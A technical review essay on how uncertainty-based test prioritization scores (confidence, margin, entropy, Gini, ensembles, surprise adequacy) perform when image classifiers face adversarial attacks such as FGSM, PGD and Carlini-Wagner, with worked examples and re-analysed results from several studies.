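Most attacks in test selection studies use the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. The gradient of the loss shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the sign of the loss gradient to change every pixel by the full budget, epsilon, in one step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, while keeping the total change to every pixel within epsilon. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same, but usually starts from a random point within the budget. Repeated steps generally move the logits further than a single step with the same budget, because they can adjust as the gradient changes.

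An attack that maximises the loss continues past the decision boundary until it runs out of steps or budget, because the loss keeps rising as the wrong class becomes more probable. With two classes, the loss is 0.69 when each class has a probability of 0.5, and 6.0 when the wrong class reaches 0.9975.

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change that is just enough to make the model misclassify the image. It minimizes the size of the change plus a penalty that shrinks as the wrong class's logit rises relative to the correct class's. Once the wrong class leads by a chosen margin, kappa, the penalty stops shrinking, so a larger change only increases the objective. With kappa at zero, a common default, the search tends to end just past the decision boundary, as does DeepFool.

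An attack's name is only a rough guide to how confident the model will be in the resulting errors. A larger kappa makes the Carlini-Wagner attack push images further past the decision boundary. An iterative attack can also end near the boundary if the program saves the first misclassified image it finds. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues point out that this is the usual practice. They found that uncertainty rose and then fell as the attack continued, so the measured uncertainty depends heavily on when the program saves the image.

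*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that the Carlini-Wagner attack produced confident errors in CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. The attack budget was only 1/255 of the brightness range, but each attack could take 100 steps. PGD, Carlini-Wagner and a third strong attack, AutoAttack, all lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets.

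### A two-class example

A linear model with two classes is the simplest one that shows the effect of attack strength. Its logit gap, the correct class's logit minus the wrong one's, is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If an attack can change each pixel by at most epsilon, the largest shift it can cause in the gap is epsilon times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, if that sum is 40 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest shift is 3 when epsilon is 0.075 and 8 when epsilon is 0.2.

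Suppose the model classifies an image correctly with a gap of +2:

| Shift | Gap after the attack | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | correct | 0.88 |
| 1 | +1 | correct | 0.73 |
| 3 | −1 | wrong | 0.73 |
| 6 | −4 | wrong | 0.982 |
| 8 | −6 | wrong | 0.9975 |

Another image, left unattacked, has a gap of +4, so the model classifies it correctly with a confidence of 0.982. A tester who labels the most uncertain images first reaches this image after the error from the shift of 3 but before the error from the shift of 8. With two classes, confidence, margin, entropy and Gini impurity all give this order. The two images are equally uncertain at a shift of 6, which is the sum of their original gaps.

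If the shift is more than twice the original gap, here above 4, the attack also makes the model more confident in the wrong class than it originally was in the right one. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes this as a common result with real networks.

The ranking can change abruptly from good to bad. If all the images in a set start with a gap of 2 and an attacker alters half of them, any shift between 2 and 4 makes every attacked image an error with less confidence than every untouched image, so AUROC is 1. Once the shift exceeds 4, every error is more confident than every correct prediction, and AUROC drops to 0. Real images start with different gaps, so the decline is gradual.

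A strong attack also reverses the order of confidence among the misclassified images, so those that the model was least sure about become its most confident errors. After a shift of 8, the model's confidence in the wrong class is 0.999 for an image that started with a gap of 1 and 0.95 for one that started with a gap of 5.

### Experiments with different budgets

*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) shows the same rise and fall in a real network. As epsilon increased in a BIM attack on one image, several uncertainty scores rose until about the point where the prediction changed, then fell as the network became confident in the wrong class.

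The study also measured how well each score separated attacked images from ordinary and noisy ones, at two budgets per dataset. The attacks started only from images that the network had classified correctly. These are the AUROC figures for predictive entropy from 50 dropout passes:

| Attack | MNIST, 0.12 | MNIST, 0.30 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.03 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.12 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 | CIFAR-10, 0.04 |
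|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| BIM | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| PGD | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| DeepFool | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

On MNIST, the larger budget severely worsened detection of the two repeated-step attacks but made little difference for the others. The attacks' objectives would suggest this, since an attack that stops near the decision boundary gains little from a bigger budget.

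On CIFAR-10, BIM and PGD instead became easier to detect. The detector was a logistic regression trained on examples of attacked images, so it may have learned to treat unusually low entropy as a sign of attack. The network was only 81% accurate on CIFAR-10, so many ordinary images probably had fairly high entropy, and attacked images that it classified very confidently stood out. On MNIST, the network is already nearly certain about ordinary images, so strongly attacked ones blend in. If this explanation is right, a tester who labelled the highest-entropy CIFAR-10 images first would have found the strongly attacked ones last.

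*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) covers a wider range of attack budgets. It tested four networks that output a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set. On MNIST, detection of PGD attacks improved and then worsened for all four as the budget grew. PostNet's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 57.7 (out of 100) at the smallest budget to 90.5 at a middle one, then fell to 50.1 at the largest.

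On Segment, a dataset of measurements from small image regions, three of the four networks ended at about 31. If attacked and ordinary inputs are equally common, the lowest possible value is 30.7, which occurs when every attacked input looks more certain than every ordinary one. These three networks therefore ranked the inputs almost exactly backwards. The study also found that FGSM attacks were easier to detect than PGD attacks but caused fewer errors.

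Even a single-step attack can produce confident errors. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) increased the perturbation size of FGSM attacks on MNIST and found that a dropout network kept the highest accuracy of the models tested but was overconfident when it was wrong.

Labelling the most confident images first can find errors sooner when a strong attack has given misclassified images low uncertainty, but a tester would need to know the attack's strength in advance. In the linear example, this reversed order helps after a shift of 8 but does harm after a shift of 3. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) tested both the assumption that attacked images have higher uncertainty and the assumption that they have lower uncertainty when detecting successful PGD attacks. Even if the tester knew the attack's strength, reversing the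 order would move errors on ordinary images towards the end, and the most confident images would still include many correct predictions.

None of these experiments compares confidence, margin, entropy, Gini impurity and the dropout scores at several attack budgets. They also measure attack detection, so they show how the scores respond to attack strength but not how many errors a tester would find.

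### Pooled attacks and the error rate

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, compared how well the scores find errors. They attacked six networks with FGSM, PGD, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, then pooled the images from all four attacks into one test set per network. FGSM, PGD and BIM had a perturbation budget of 8/255, and Carlini-Wagner had a kappa of zero.

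Their measure, RAUC, is the ratio to a perfect ranking that Byun and colleagues used, which rises with the error rate. These are the averages over the six networks:

| Score | RAUC, first 500 images | RAUC, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.964 | 0.895 |
| Gini impurity | 0.964 | 0.895 |
| Entropy | 0.963 | 0.895 |
| Margin | 0.944 | 0.893 |
| Random order | 0.795 | 0.834 |

The scores look excellent until one notices how well random order did. A random ranking has an expected RAUC of 0.5/(1 − e/2), where e is the error rate, so 0.834 means that about 80% of the images were errors. The same formula gives an approximate error rate for each network, which makes it possible to convert the results to AUROC. Here are the figures for confidence:

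| Network and data | Error rate under attack | RAUC, clean | RAUC, attacked | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66% | 0.942 | 0.836 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 66% | 0.909 | 0.874 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 80% | 0.889 | 0.904 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 82% | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-152, Tiny ImageNet | 91% | 0.898 | 0.937 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
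| DenseNet-201, Tiny ImageNet | 91% | 0.873 | 0.911 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

Under attack, RAUC rose on four of the six networks, but AUROC fell on all six. On DenseNet-201, ranking images by confidence did no better than chance over the whole queue, even though nearly all of the first 500 images were errors.

Pooling the attacks makes it impossible to tell which ones lowered the AUROC. The pooled AUROC averages how well each attack's errors rank against all the correct predictions, weighting each attack by the number of errors it produced. An AUROC of 0.70 could therefore mean 0.70 for every attack, or 1.0 for half of the errors, such as those close to a boundary, and 0.40 for the rest. The good results for the first 500 images fit the second possibility, but Liu and colleagues give no results for individual attacks. They acknowledge that different attack settings could change the ranking of the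 uncertainty scores.

The averages also hide differences between the scores on the first images in the ranking. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, margin had the best RAUC for the first 500 images on VGG-11, 0.974 against 0.927 for confidence. On ResNet-152, however, margin was worse than random order, with 0.877 against 0.988 for confidence. Margin ranks images close to a decision boundary first, because their top two classes are nearly equal. This should help it find images misclassified under this attack. One possible reason for the poor result on ResNet-152 is that failed attacks also leave correctly classified images close to a boundary, and margin ranks those first too.

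Dropout had an average RAUC of 0.684 for the first 500 images, also worse than random. This result is hard to trust because the same dropout score was worse than random even on clean CIFAR-100 images.

Liu and colleagues' own method, NCIP, did better over the whole queue, with an average RAUC of 0.937. It is based on neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their average and the classes spread out evenly. NCIP uses the arrangement of the class weights to pick 30 varied versions of the network saved at different stages of training. It then measures how much their probabilities for an image differ from the final network's, and adds a term for the final network's margin. On DenseNet-201, its AUROC under attack works out at about 0.76, compared with 0.48 for confidence.

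This probably works because the attacks target the final network. A version saved earlier may classify an image differently even when the final network misclassifies it with high confidence. Only testers who have those saved versions can use the method.

Li and colleagues also mixed attacks, but with much worse results for the scores. They applied one of five attacks, chosen at random, to each image: FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool. Half of each test set consisted of attacked images and the other half of clean ones. These are the APFD figures:

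| Data | Confidence, clean | Confidence, half attacked | Margin, half attacked | Entropy, half attacked | Gini, half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.837 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.520 | 0.516 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.771 | 0.496 | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.496 |
| SVHN | 0.887 | 0.503 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.869 | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.843 |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On the first three datasets, the APFDs of all four scores were so close to 0.5 that the scores were practically useless.

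The scores still found ordinary errors on clean images, so the attacked errors alone must have ranked worse than the errors overall. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 20% of clean images. If every attack succeeded, an overall APFD of 0.496 implies that confidence separated attacked errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of about 0.42.

The attacks on ImageNet-100 seem to have been less successful, which may be why it looks like an exception. The best method in the study had an APFD of 0.851 on this dataset, which is possible only if the network misclassified at most 30% of the images. It misclassified 11% of the clean images, so it can have misclassified no more than about half of the attacked ones. The high APFD is therefore weak evidence that the scores work well under strong attacks on larger images.

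The two CIFAR-10 studies differed in their networks, attacks and share of clean images, any of which could explain why one reported AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.75 and the other about 0.5. Ma and colleagues analyzed five attacks separately and found that confidence correlated well with errors under each of them. A single number for "attacked images" is hard to interpret without the settings and success rate of each attack.

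### Ambiguous images and attacked images

An image just past a decision boundary is ambiguous to the model, but a person usually sees a clear cat or digit. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella compared truly ambiguous images, which they generated between two classes, with images from four attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool.

They also tested detectors that do not rely on the output probabilities: two surprise scores, based on internal activations, and an autoencoder, which flags images that it reconstructs poorly. The figures are AUROC for separating each kind of image from ordinary ones, for digits and then clothing:

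| Detector | Ambiguous images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| Margin | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| Gini impurity | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87, 0.73 | 0.78, 0.61 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.48, 0.31 | 0.93, 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.95, 0.80 |

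The detectors that did well on ambiguous images did worse on attacked ones, and vice versa. The four single-pass scores were indistinguishable under attack, and mutual information was no better, although Smith and Gal had found a large advantage for it under BIM. These results again pool all four attacks.

The study's design favoured this split to some extent. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella added ambiguous images to the training data, so the network had already been trained on images like the ambiguous ones in the test set. A detector that looks for unusual activations was therefore unlikely to flag them. Ambiguous images might have produced more unusual activations in a network trained only on ordinary images.

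How well the probability scores work depends heavily on the choice of attacks. A stronger attack could push the wrong class's probability close to 100% and make these scores ineffective. An attacker could probably also fool the activation-based detectors by targeting them, though this would be harder.

This difference matters to testers because an unlabelled batch can contain both ambiguous and attacked images. Networks often misclassify ambiguous images, so ranking by surprise alone would put many errors near the end of the list. But the high AUROCs for attacked images don't show that surprise can find errors among them, because they came from comparing attacked images with ordinary ones, without separating successful attacks from failed ones.

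### Attacks on the uncertainty score

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack are designed to change the prediction, and any effect on the uncertainty score is a side effect. An attacker can also target the score directly. This can take a smaller change to the image, because the predicted class can stay the same.

In the two-class model, suppose a correct prediction has a gap of 2 and an error has a gap of 1 in favour of the wrong class. The error ranks first in the queue, as it should, because its gap is smaller. Shifting each gap by 0.6 can reduce the correct prediction's gap to 1.4 and increase the error's to 1.6, which swaps their order. Neither predicted class changes, so accuracy stays the same. Making the correct prediction wrong would take a shift of more than 2.

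Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, tested an attack of this kind on ImageNet. It makes the model less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong, and discards any change that would alter a prediction. In the version below, they could see only the target model's predicted labels, and computed the changes from ten substitute networks. The measure is AURC, the average error rate among accepted images, so lower is better. A random order has an expected AURC equal to the model's error rate:

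| Network | Random order | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.240 | 0.070 | 0.142 | 0.437 | 0.457 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.223 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.282 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.237 | 0.318 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.229 | 0.067 | 0.081 | 0.210 | 0.360 |
| VGG16 | 0.265 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.208 | 0.298 |

At the largest budget, confidence ranked the images worse than random order on all five networks, while their accuracy did not change. For ResNet-50, a budget of 0.005, slightly more than one brightness level out of 255, was enough to have this effect. ResNet-50 was affected most, probably because all ten substitutes were also ResNet-50s. When Galil and El-Yaniv had full access to EfficientNet-B0 and used the same budget, almost all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

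Repeated passes gave limited protection. For VGG16 with 30 dropout passes, AURC rose from 0.086 to 0.261 at the largest budget, which is a little better than plain confidence but close to random order. The attack did not use dropout, so an attacker would not need to know that the tester uses it. Galil and El-Yaniv also found that standard adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, did not help much.

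The method requires the correct labels, or a good substitute such as another accurate model, which is the main obstacle for the attacker. Without either, the attacker cannot tell which predictions to make more confident.

Ledda and colleagues studied attacks that need no labels because they lower the uncertainty of every image they alter, whether the prediction is right or wrong. On CIFAR-10, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, these attacks sharply reduced both entropy and the variance between passes without reducing accuracy. They harm a ranking by uncertainty when the attacker alters only some images, because this can change the order. Lowering every score would not by itself do so. In a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the network had never learned, attacking the unfamiliar images eventually made them look more certain than the familiar ones. The network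 misclassifies all the unfamiliar images, so a tester checking the most uncertain images first would have found those errors last.

The two studies disagree about ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than a single network, while Ledda and colleagues found them the least robust of the methods they tested and dropout the most robust. The studies used different attacks and datasets and compared ensembles with different methods, so neither result settles which method is safer.

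An attacker can also change the prediction and lower the uncertainty at the same time. Ledda and colleagues describe an early dropout defence that detected 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, with 1% false alarms, by looking for high variance between passes. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that also reduced this variance. It got past the defence 98% of the time, though it needed a large change to the image. Mutual information's good results against BIM could be just as fragile, because BIM isn't designed to control disagreement between passes.

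Some attacks are designed to be hard to notice. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes one that gives each image a random target confidence. It does less damage than always pushing confidence towards the extremes, but leaves a more natural spread of confidences.

Results for FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner images give an optimistic picture of how well a score would work against an attacker who knows the tester uses it. The attacker could make misclassified images rank low so that they go unlabelled, or make correctly classified images rank high so that they use up the labelling budget. A tester who expects this can use part of the budget to label randomly chosen images, because changing an image doesn't affect its chance of being chosen at random.

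## Direct comparisons on transformed and attacked images

Most experiments on transformed images used different networks and measures from experiments on attacked images, so their results are hard to compare. Two studies ranked errors under both transformations and attacks. Demir computed confidence, margin and entropy from a single network, an ensemble and a network with random weights. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared entropy and Gini impurity with 13 other ways of choosing test inputs.

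### Deep ensembles and Flipout

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their final weights also differ, so they can give different predictions for images whose class the training data does not determine. Demir trained five such networks for each network tested.

Variational inference trains one network but learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single value. Each pass then draws new weights, much as Monte Carlo dropout draws a new mask. Demir ran five passes per image. Flipout, a method for training these networks, makes training less noisy by randomly flipping the sign of each weight's random deviation from its mean, so that every image in a batch gets its own variation. Using Flipout in every layer worked for two small networks, but larger ones failed to converge or became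 very inaccurate, so Demir used it in only some of their layers.

The thesis describes two ways of combining the five outputs. The methods chapter describes computing a score for each output and averaging the scores, while the experiments chapter describes averaging the probabilities first and then computing one score. The two can give very different scores when the networks disagree. If one network gives (0.99, 0.01) and another gives (0.01, 0.99), each has an uncertainty of 0.01 by the confidence score, so the average score is also 0.01. Averaging the probabilities first gives (0.50, 0.50) and an uncertainty of 0.50. Averaging the scores discards the disagreement that the ensemble was meant to reveal, and it is unclear which method produced the results.

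### What the test sets contained

Demir first published this experiment with Aysu Betin Can and Elif Surer in 2023. It used LeNet-5 and LeNet-1 on MNIST, and ResNet-32 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. The transformations were blur, brightness, translation and rotation, with a random strength for each image. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, each with one setting per dataset, so the experiment cannot show how the scores change as an attack gets stronger.

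Demir then used a type of autoencoder to estimate how well each image fitted the training data, and removed those that looked too different. This filter was accurate for digits, but on CIFAR-10 it misjudged about 17% of the images used to set its threshold.

The filter removed most FGSM and PGD images but kept 99% of the Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST and 83.5% on CIFAR-10. The attacked sets therefore contain mainly errors from Carlini-Wagner, which tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where uncertainty scores work best. The filter also removed 54.2% of the translated digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the PGD budget of 0.3 on CIFAR-10 was nearly ten times the 8/255 that Liu and colleagues used.

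### Ensembles helped with transformations but not with attacks

These are the APFDs on the filtered sets. Each cell gives the transformed images first and the attacked images second:

| Source and score | LeNet-5 | LeNet-1 | ResNet-32 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, confidence | 0.910, 0.844 | 0.863, 0.746 | 0.825, 0.675 | 0.799, 0.686 |
| Single network, margin | 0.910, 0.843 | 0.864, 0.746 | 0.823, 0.674 | 0.799, 0.686 |
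| Single network, entropy | 0.910, 0.845 | 0.857, 0.743 | 0.827, 0.676 | 0.799, 0.687 |
| Single network, Gini | 0.910, 0.845 | 0.861, 0.744 | 0.828, 0.676 | 0.801, 0.686 |
| Ensemble, confidence | 0.919, 0.803 | 0.893, 0.723 | 0.827, 0.603 | 0.800, 0.605 |
| Ensemble, margin | 0.918, 0.806 | 0.892, 0.723 | 0.818, 0.602 | 0.798, 0.605 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 0.918, 0.806 | 0.887, 0.722 | 0.830, 0.603 | 0.802, 0.606 |
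| Flipout, confidence | 0.874, 0.768 | 0.802, 0.676 | 0.770, 0.599 | 0.751, 0.577 |
| Flipout, margin | 0.873, 0.768 | 0.801, 0.676 | 0.755, 0.598 | 0.751, 0.576 |
| Flipout, entropy | 0.872, 0.770 | 0.800, 0.676 | 0.776, 0.602 | 0.752, 0.577 |

The four single-network scores never differed by more than 0.007 on the same set. Whether the probabilities came from a single network, an ensemble or Flipout mattered more. Ensembles ranked errors better than single networks on transformed digits, made little difference on transformed CIFAR-10 images, and did worse on attacked images for all four networks. Flipout did worse than a single network everywhere.

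Demir gives a convincing reason for the ensembles' poor results under attack. The attacker computes each change against the network under test, and the change may not fool other networks. Suppose the network under test wrongly calls a dog a cat, with 0.6 confidence, while all five ensemble members call it a dog with 0.99 confidence. The ensemble's low uncertainty is appropriate for its own correct prediction, but it ranks the image among those the tested network is least likely to have misclassified. Both ways of combining the outputs have this problem, because the five members agree. Comparing the ensemble's predicted class with the tested network's would reveal the error, and Demir later used this comparison in a model that combines several scores.

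The correlation between score and error shows the same pattern. On ResNet-32, the correlation for single-network confidence fell from 0.59 on transformed images to 0.46 on attacked ones, while the correlation for ensemble confidence fell further, from 0.60 to 0.29.

Comparing scores on the same set of images is safer than comparing results between the transformed and attacked sets. Demir reports that LeNet-1 classified 7.0% of the attacked images correctly. At that error rate, even a perfect ranking would have an APFD of only 0.535, but the reported APFD for confidence is 0.746. The reported APFDs for the other three networks also exceed the maximum possible, so the ranked sets probably also included unattacked images. The drop in APFD from transformed to attacked images is therefore weak evidence of how much the rankings worsened.

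### Margin at the front of the queue

Demir also measured the area ratio to a perfect ranking, as Byun and colleagues did. Over the whole queue, the single-network scores again nearly tied. On attacked images, confidence had ratios of 0.98, 0.96, 0.82 and 0.89 for the four networks in the order of the table above, and margin had exactly the same. Over the first 100 labels, however, they differed:

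| Source and score | LeNet-5 | LeNet-1 | ResNet-32 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, confidence | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.93 | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.73, 0.89 |
| Single network, margin | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.58, 0.69 | 0.66, 0.49 | 0.67, 0.70 |
| Single network, entropy | 0.57, 0.94 | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.91 | 0.74, 0.93 |
| Single network, Gini | 0.59, 0.94 | 0.53, 0.91 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.73, 0.92 |
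| Ensemble, confidence | 0.61, 0.86 | 0.74, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.81 |
| Ensemble, margin | 0.57, 0.85 | 0.59, 0.96 | 0.65, 0.78 | 0.59, 0.80 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 0.59, 0.88 | 0.72, 0.99 | 0.66, 0.83 | 0.76, 0.80 |

Single-network margin was the worst of these scores on attacked images for every network. On ResNet-32, its ratio was 0.49, compared with 0.87 for confidence. With 1,000 labels, the ratios were 0.74 and 0.75. As with Liu and colleagues' results for ResNet-152, margin may have done poorly because failed attacks left correctly classified images near a boundary. A tester who expects attacks and can label only 100 images would do better with entropy or Gini.

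The area ratios are also inconsistent with the APFDs. Each ratio divides a ranking's area by that of a perfect ranking, which is less than 1, so it should be larger than the APFD. But on the transformed digits, LeNet-5's confidence has an APFD of 0.910 and a whole-queue ratio of 0.89. The two measures evidently do not describe the same curves, which is another reason to compare scores only within a column.

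### With the removed images put back

Demir repeated the test without the filter, pooling transformed, attacked and artificially generated images. These APFDs are all below the maximum for the stated accuracies. If those accuracies describe the ranked sets, the APFDs convert to the AUROCs in brackets:

| Score | LeNet-5 | LeNet-1 | ResNet-32 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 21.6% | 29.8% | 50.7% | 50.8% |
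| Single network, confidence | 0.817 (0.90) | 0.770 (0.88) | 0.602 (0.71) | 0.595 (0.69) |
| Ensemble, confidence | 0.794 (0.88) | 0.784 (0.90) | 0.642 (0.79) | 0.626 (0.76) |
| Flipout, confidence | 0.735 (0.80) | 0.708 (0.80) | 0.622 (0.75) | 0.625 (0.75) |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.815 (0.90) | 0.802 (0.93) | 0.659 (0.82) | 0.682 (0.87) |

Demir is too harsh in describing the CIFAR-10 rankings as close to random. An APFD of 0.60 looks close to the 0.50 expected from a random ranking, but half the images were errors, so even a perfect ranking would reach only 0.75.

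Ensembles now beat single networks on CIFAR-10, although they lost on the filtered attacks, possibly because the filter had removed FGSM and PGD images. These strong attacks can make the tested network confident in a wrong class, while networks that the attacker did not target may be uncertain about the same noisy images. If so, whether an ensemble helps depends on the attack. As in other pooled sets, a score can also do better by being higher for the types of image that cause the most errors.

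### Errors found per 125 labels

Zhang and colleagues counted errors at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels and averaged the counts, so each figure is for an average budget of 125 labels. They tested 22 classification settings: seven with handwritten digits, seven with Android apps that a model labels as malware or harmless, and eight with film reviews. In each set with corrupted, attacked or otherwise unfamiliar inputs, half the inputs were ordinary. They did not test confidence, margin or dropout.

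| Test set | Stated accuracy | Random choice | Gini | Entropy | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 98.68% | 1.00 | 51.25 | 50.25 | 59.75 |
| MNIST, half corrupted | 92.07% | 14.25 | 76.75 | about 73 | 115.00 |
| MNIST, half attacked | 50.06% | 61.25 | 118.25 | about 117 | 125.00 |
| Film reviews, original | 87.57% | 18.00 | 62.75 | 62.75 | 118.75 |
| Film reviews, half corrupted | 74.99% | 34.75 | 61.25 | 61.25 | 120.75 |
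| Android apps, original | 99.23% | 0.25 | 36.00 | 36.50 | 88.25 |
| Android apps, half attacked | 57.28% | 11.00 | 39.75 | 40.00 | 124.00 |

The MNIST rows are for LeNet-5. The two approximate entropy counts come from the gap the study reports between accuracy on the chosen images and accuracy on the whole set.

Gini found 61% errors on the corrupted digits and 95% on the attacked ones, but its advantage over random choice fell from 5.4 times to 1.9 times. Both changes come largely from the error rate. When half the images are errors, this advantage, or lift, cannot exceed 2, so Gini's 1.9 is close to the best possible. On the corrupted digits, the 7.9% error rate would allow a lift of up to 12.6. (Random choice was also lucky there, finding 14.25 errors when the stated accuracy implies about 10. Using the expected number raises Gini's lift to 7.7.)

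A fairer comparison asks how much more likely Gini was to select an error than a correct prediction:

| MNIST set | Share of all errors selected | Share of all correct predictions selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8% | 0.75% | 52 |
| Half corrupted | 9.7% | 0.52% | 18 |
| Half attacked | 2.4% | 0.13% | 18 |

By this measure, Gini was much less selective on both altered sets than on the original digits. Its precision under attack was 95% because the attacked set contained so many errors. The comparison is rough because the same number of labels covers a much smaller share of the errors in the attacked set. The most uncertain 2.4% of errors are probably the easiest to find, so the high precision is weak evidence of how well Gini finds confident errors, which are ranked lower.

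### Two checks on the figures

Gini and entropy have identical error counts on the film reviews, as expected from the algebra for two classes. The Android task also has two classes, and its counts are equal or nearly equal.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the errors into clusters, on the theory that similar errors share a cause. On one set of film reviews, Gini and entropy each found 59.75 errors, but these formed 2.75 clusters for Gini and 4.00 for entropy. If both scores chose the same reviews, the whole difference came from the clustering, so small differences in cluster counts mean little.

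The stated accuracy of 57.28% for the attacked Android apps is hard to reconcile with the results. At that accuracy, random choice should find about 53 errors per 125 labels, but it found 11. Its accuracy estimate was also off by only 1.33 percentage points on average, which together with the 11 errors implies a true accuracy of about 91%. Gini found 39.75 errors, which is 3.6 times as many as random choice found, but would be worse than chance if the stated accuracy were correct.

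The attacked film reviews have a similar problem. Their stated accuracy of 42.89% implies about 71 errors from random choice, which found 39.

### Do the rankings stay stable?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods rank in largely the same order across types of shift, so a tester need not change methods for each one. Demir concludes that some uncertainty scores perform inadequately on attacked data. These conclusions are compatible, because every method could find errors less reliably after a shift while the best one still ranked first. For example, Gini and entropy had similar results on all three MNIST sets, although Gini's selectivity fell by about two thirds.

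The studies also tested different things. In Demir's results, the ranking changes most clearly between ensembles and single networks, but Zhang and colleagues did not test ensembles. Zhang's main comparison stopped at 200 labels, while APFD covers the whole queue.

The stability has exceptions even within the 2026 study. Neuron coverage found 2.75 errors on the original Android apps, compared with Gini's 36, but 65.75 on the attacked apps, compared with Gini's 39.75. Another method scores inputs by how unusual their activations are. It found 8.5 errors on the original film reviews, compared with Gini's 62.75, but 72.25 on the corrupted ones, compared with Gini's 61.25. It seems reasonable to expect stability for closely related scores such as Gini and entropy, but not for all methods.

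### Distance-based surprise adequacy

The method that found the most errors in the 2026 study does not use the softmax probabilities as its score. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed measuring how far an input's internal activations lie from those of the training data. Their distance-based version, DSA, works in three steps:

1. Among the training examples for which the network predicts the same class as for the new input, find the one with the closest activations. Call it A.
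2. From A, find the closest training example for which the network predicts a different class. Call it B.
3. Divide the distance from the new input to A by the distance from A to B.

For example, suppose the network classifies a new image as the digit 3. If the image is 2 units from A, and A is 8 units from B, DSA is 0.25. If it is instead 6 units from A, DSA is 0.75 and the image ranks as more surprising. The division adjusts for how far apart the classes are in that region.

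Zhang and colleagues placed DSA in the statistically best group in 21 of 22 settings. DSA found an average of 105.11 errors per 125 labels, compared with 59.14 for Gini and 58.60 for entropy. The exception was LeNet-1 on original MNIST, where DSA found 45.25 errors and Gini found 68.75.

Earlier studies were much less favourable. Ma and colleagues reported in 2019 that uncertainty scores significantly outperformed surprise adequacy, and Weiss and Tonella found in 2022 that DeepGini did better than every surprise method they tested. Byun and colleagues found nearly a tie. They trained four networks on MNIST and tested them on digits from EMNIST, a related collection of handwriting. These are their area ratios, in percent:

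| Network | Softmax entropy | Dropout, 100 passes | DSA, last layer | DSA, last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.80 | 93.57 | 94.26 | 92.80 |
| B | 91.10 | 91.21 | 90.99 | 87.06 |
| C | 89.30 | 89.35 | 88.98 | 89.26 |
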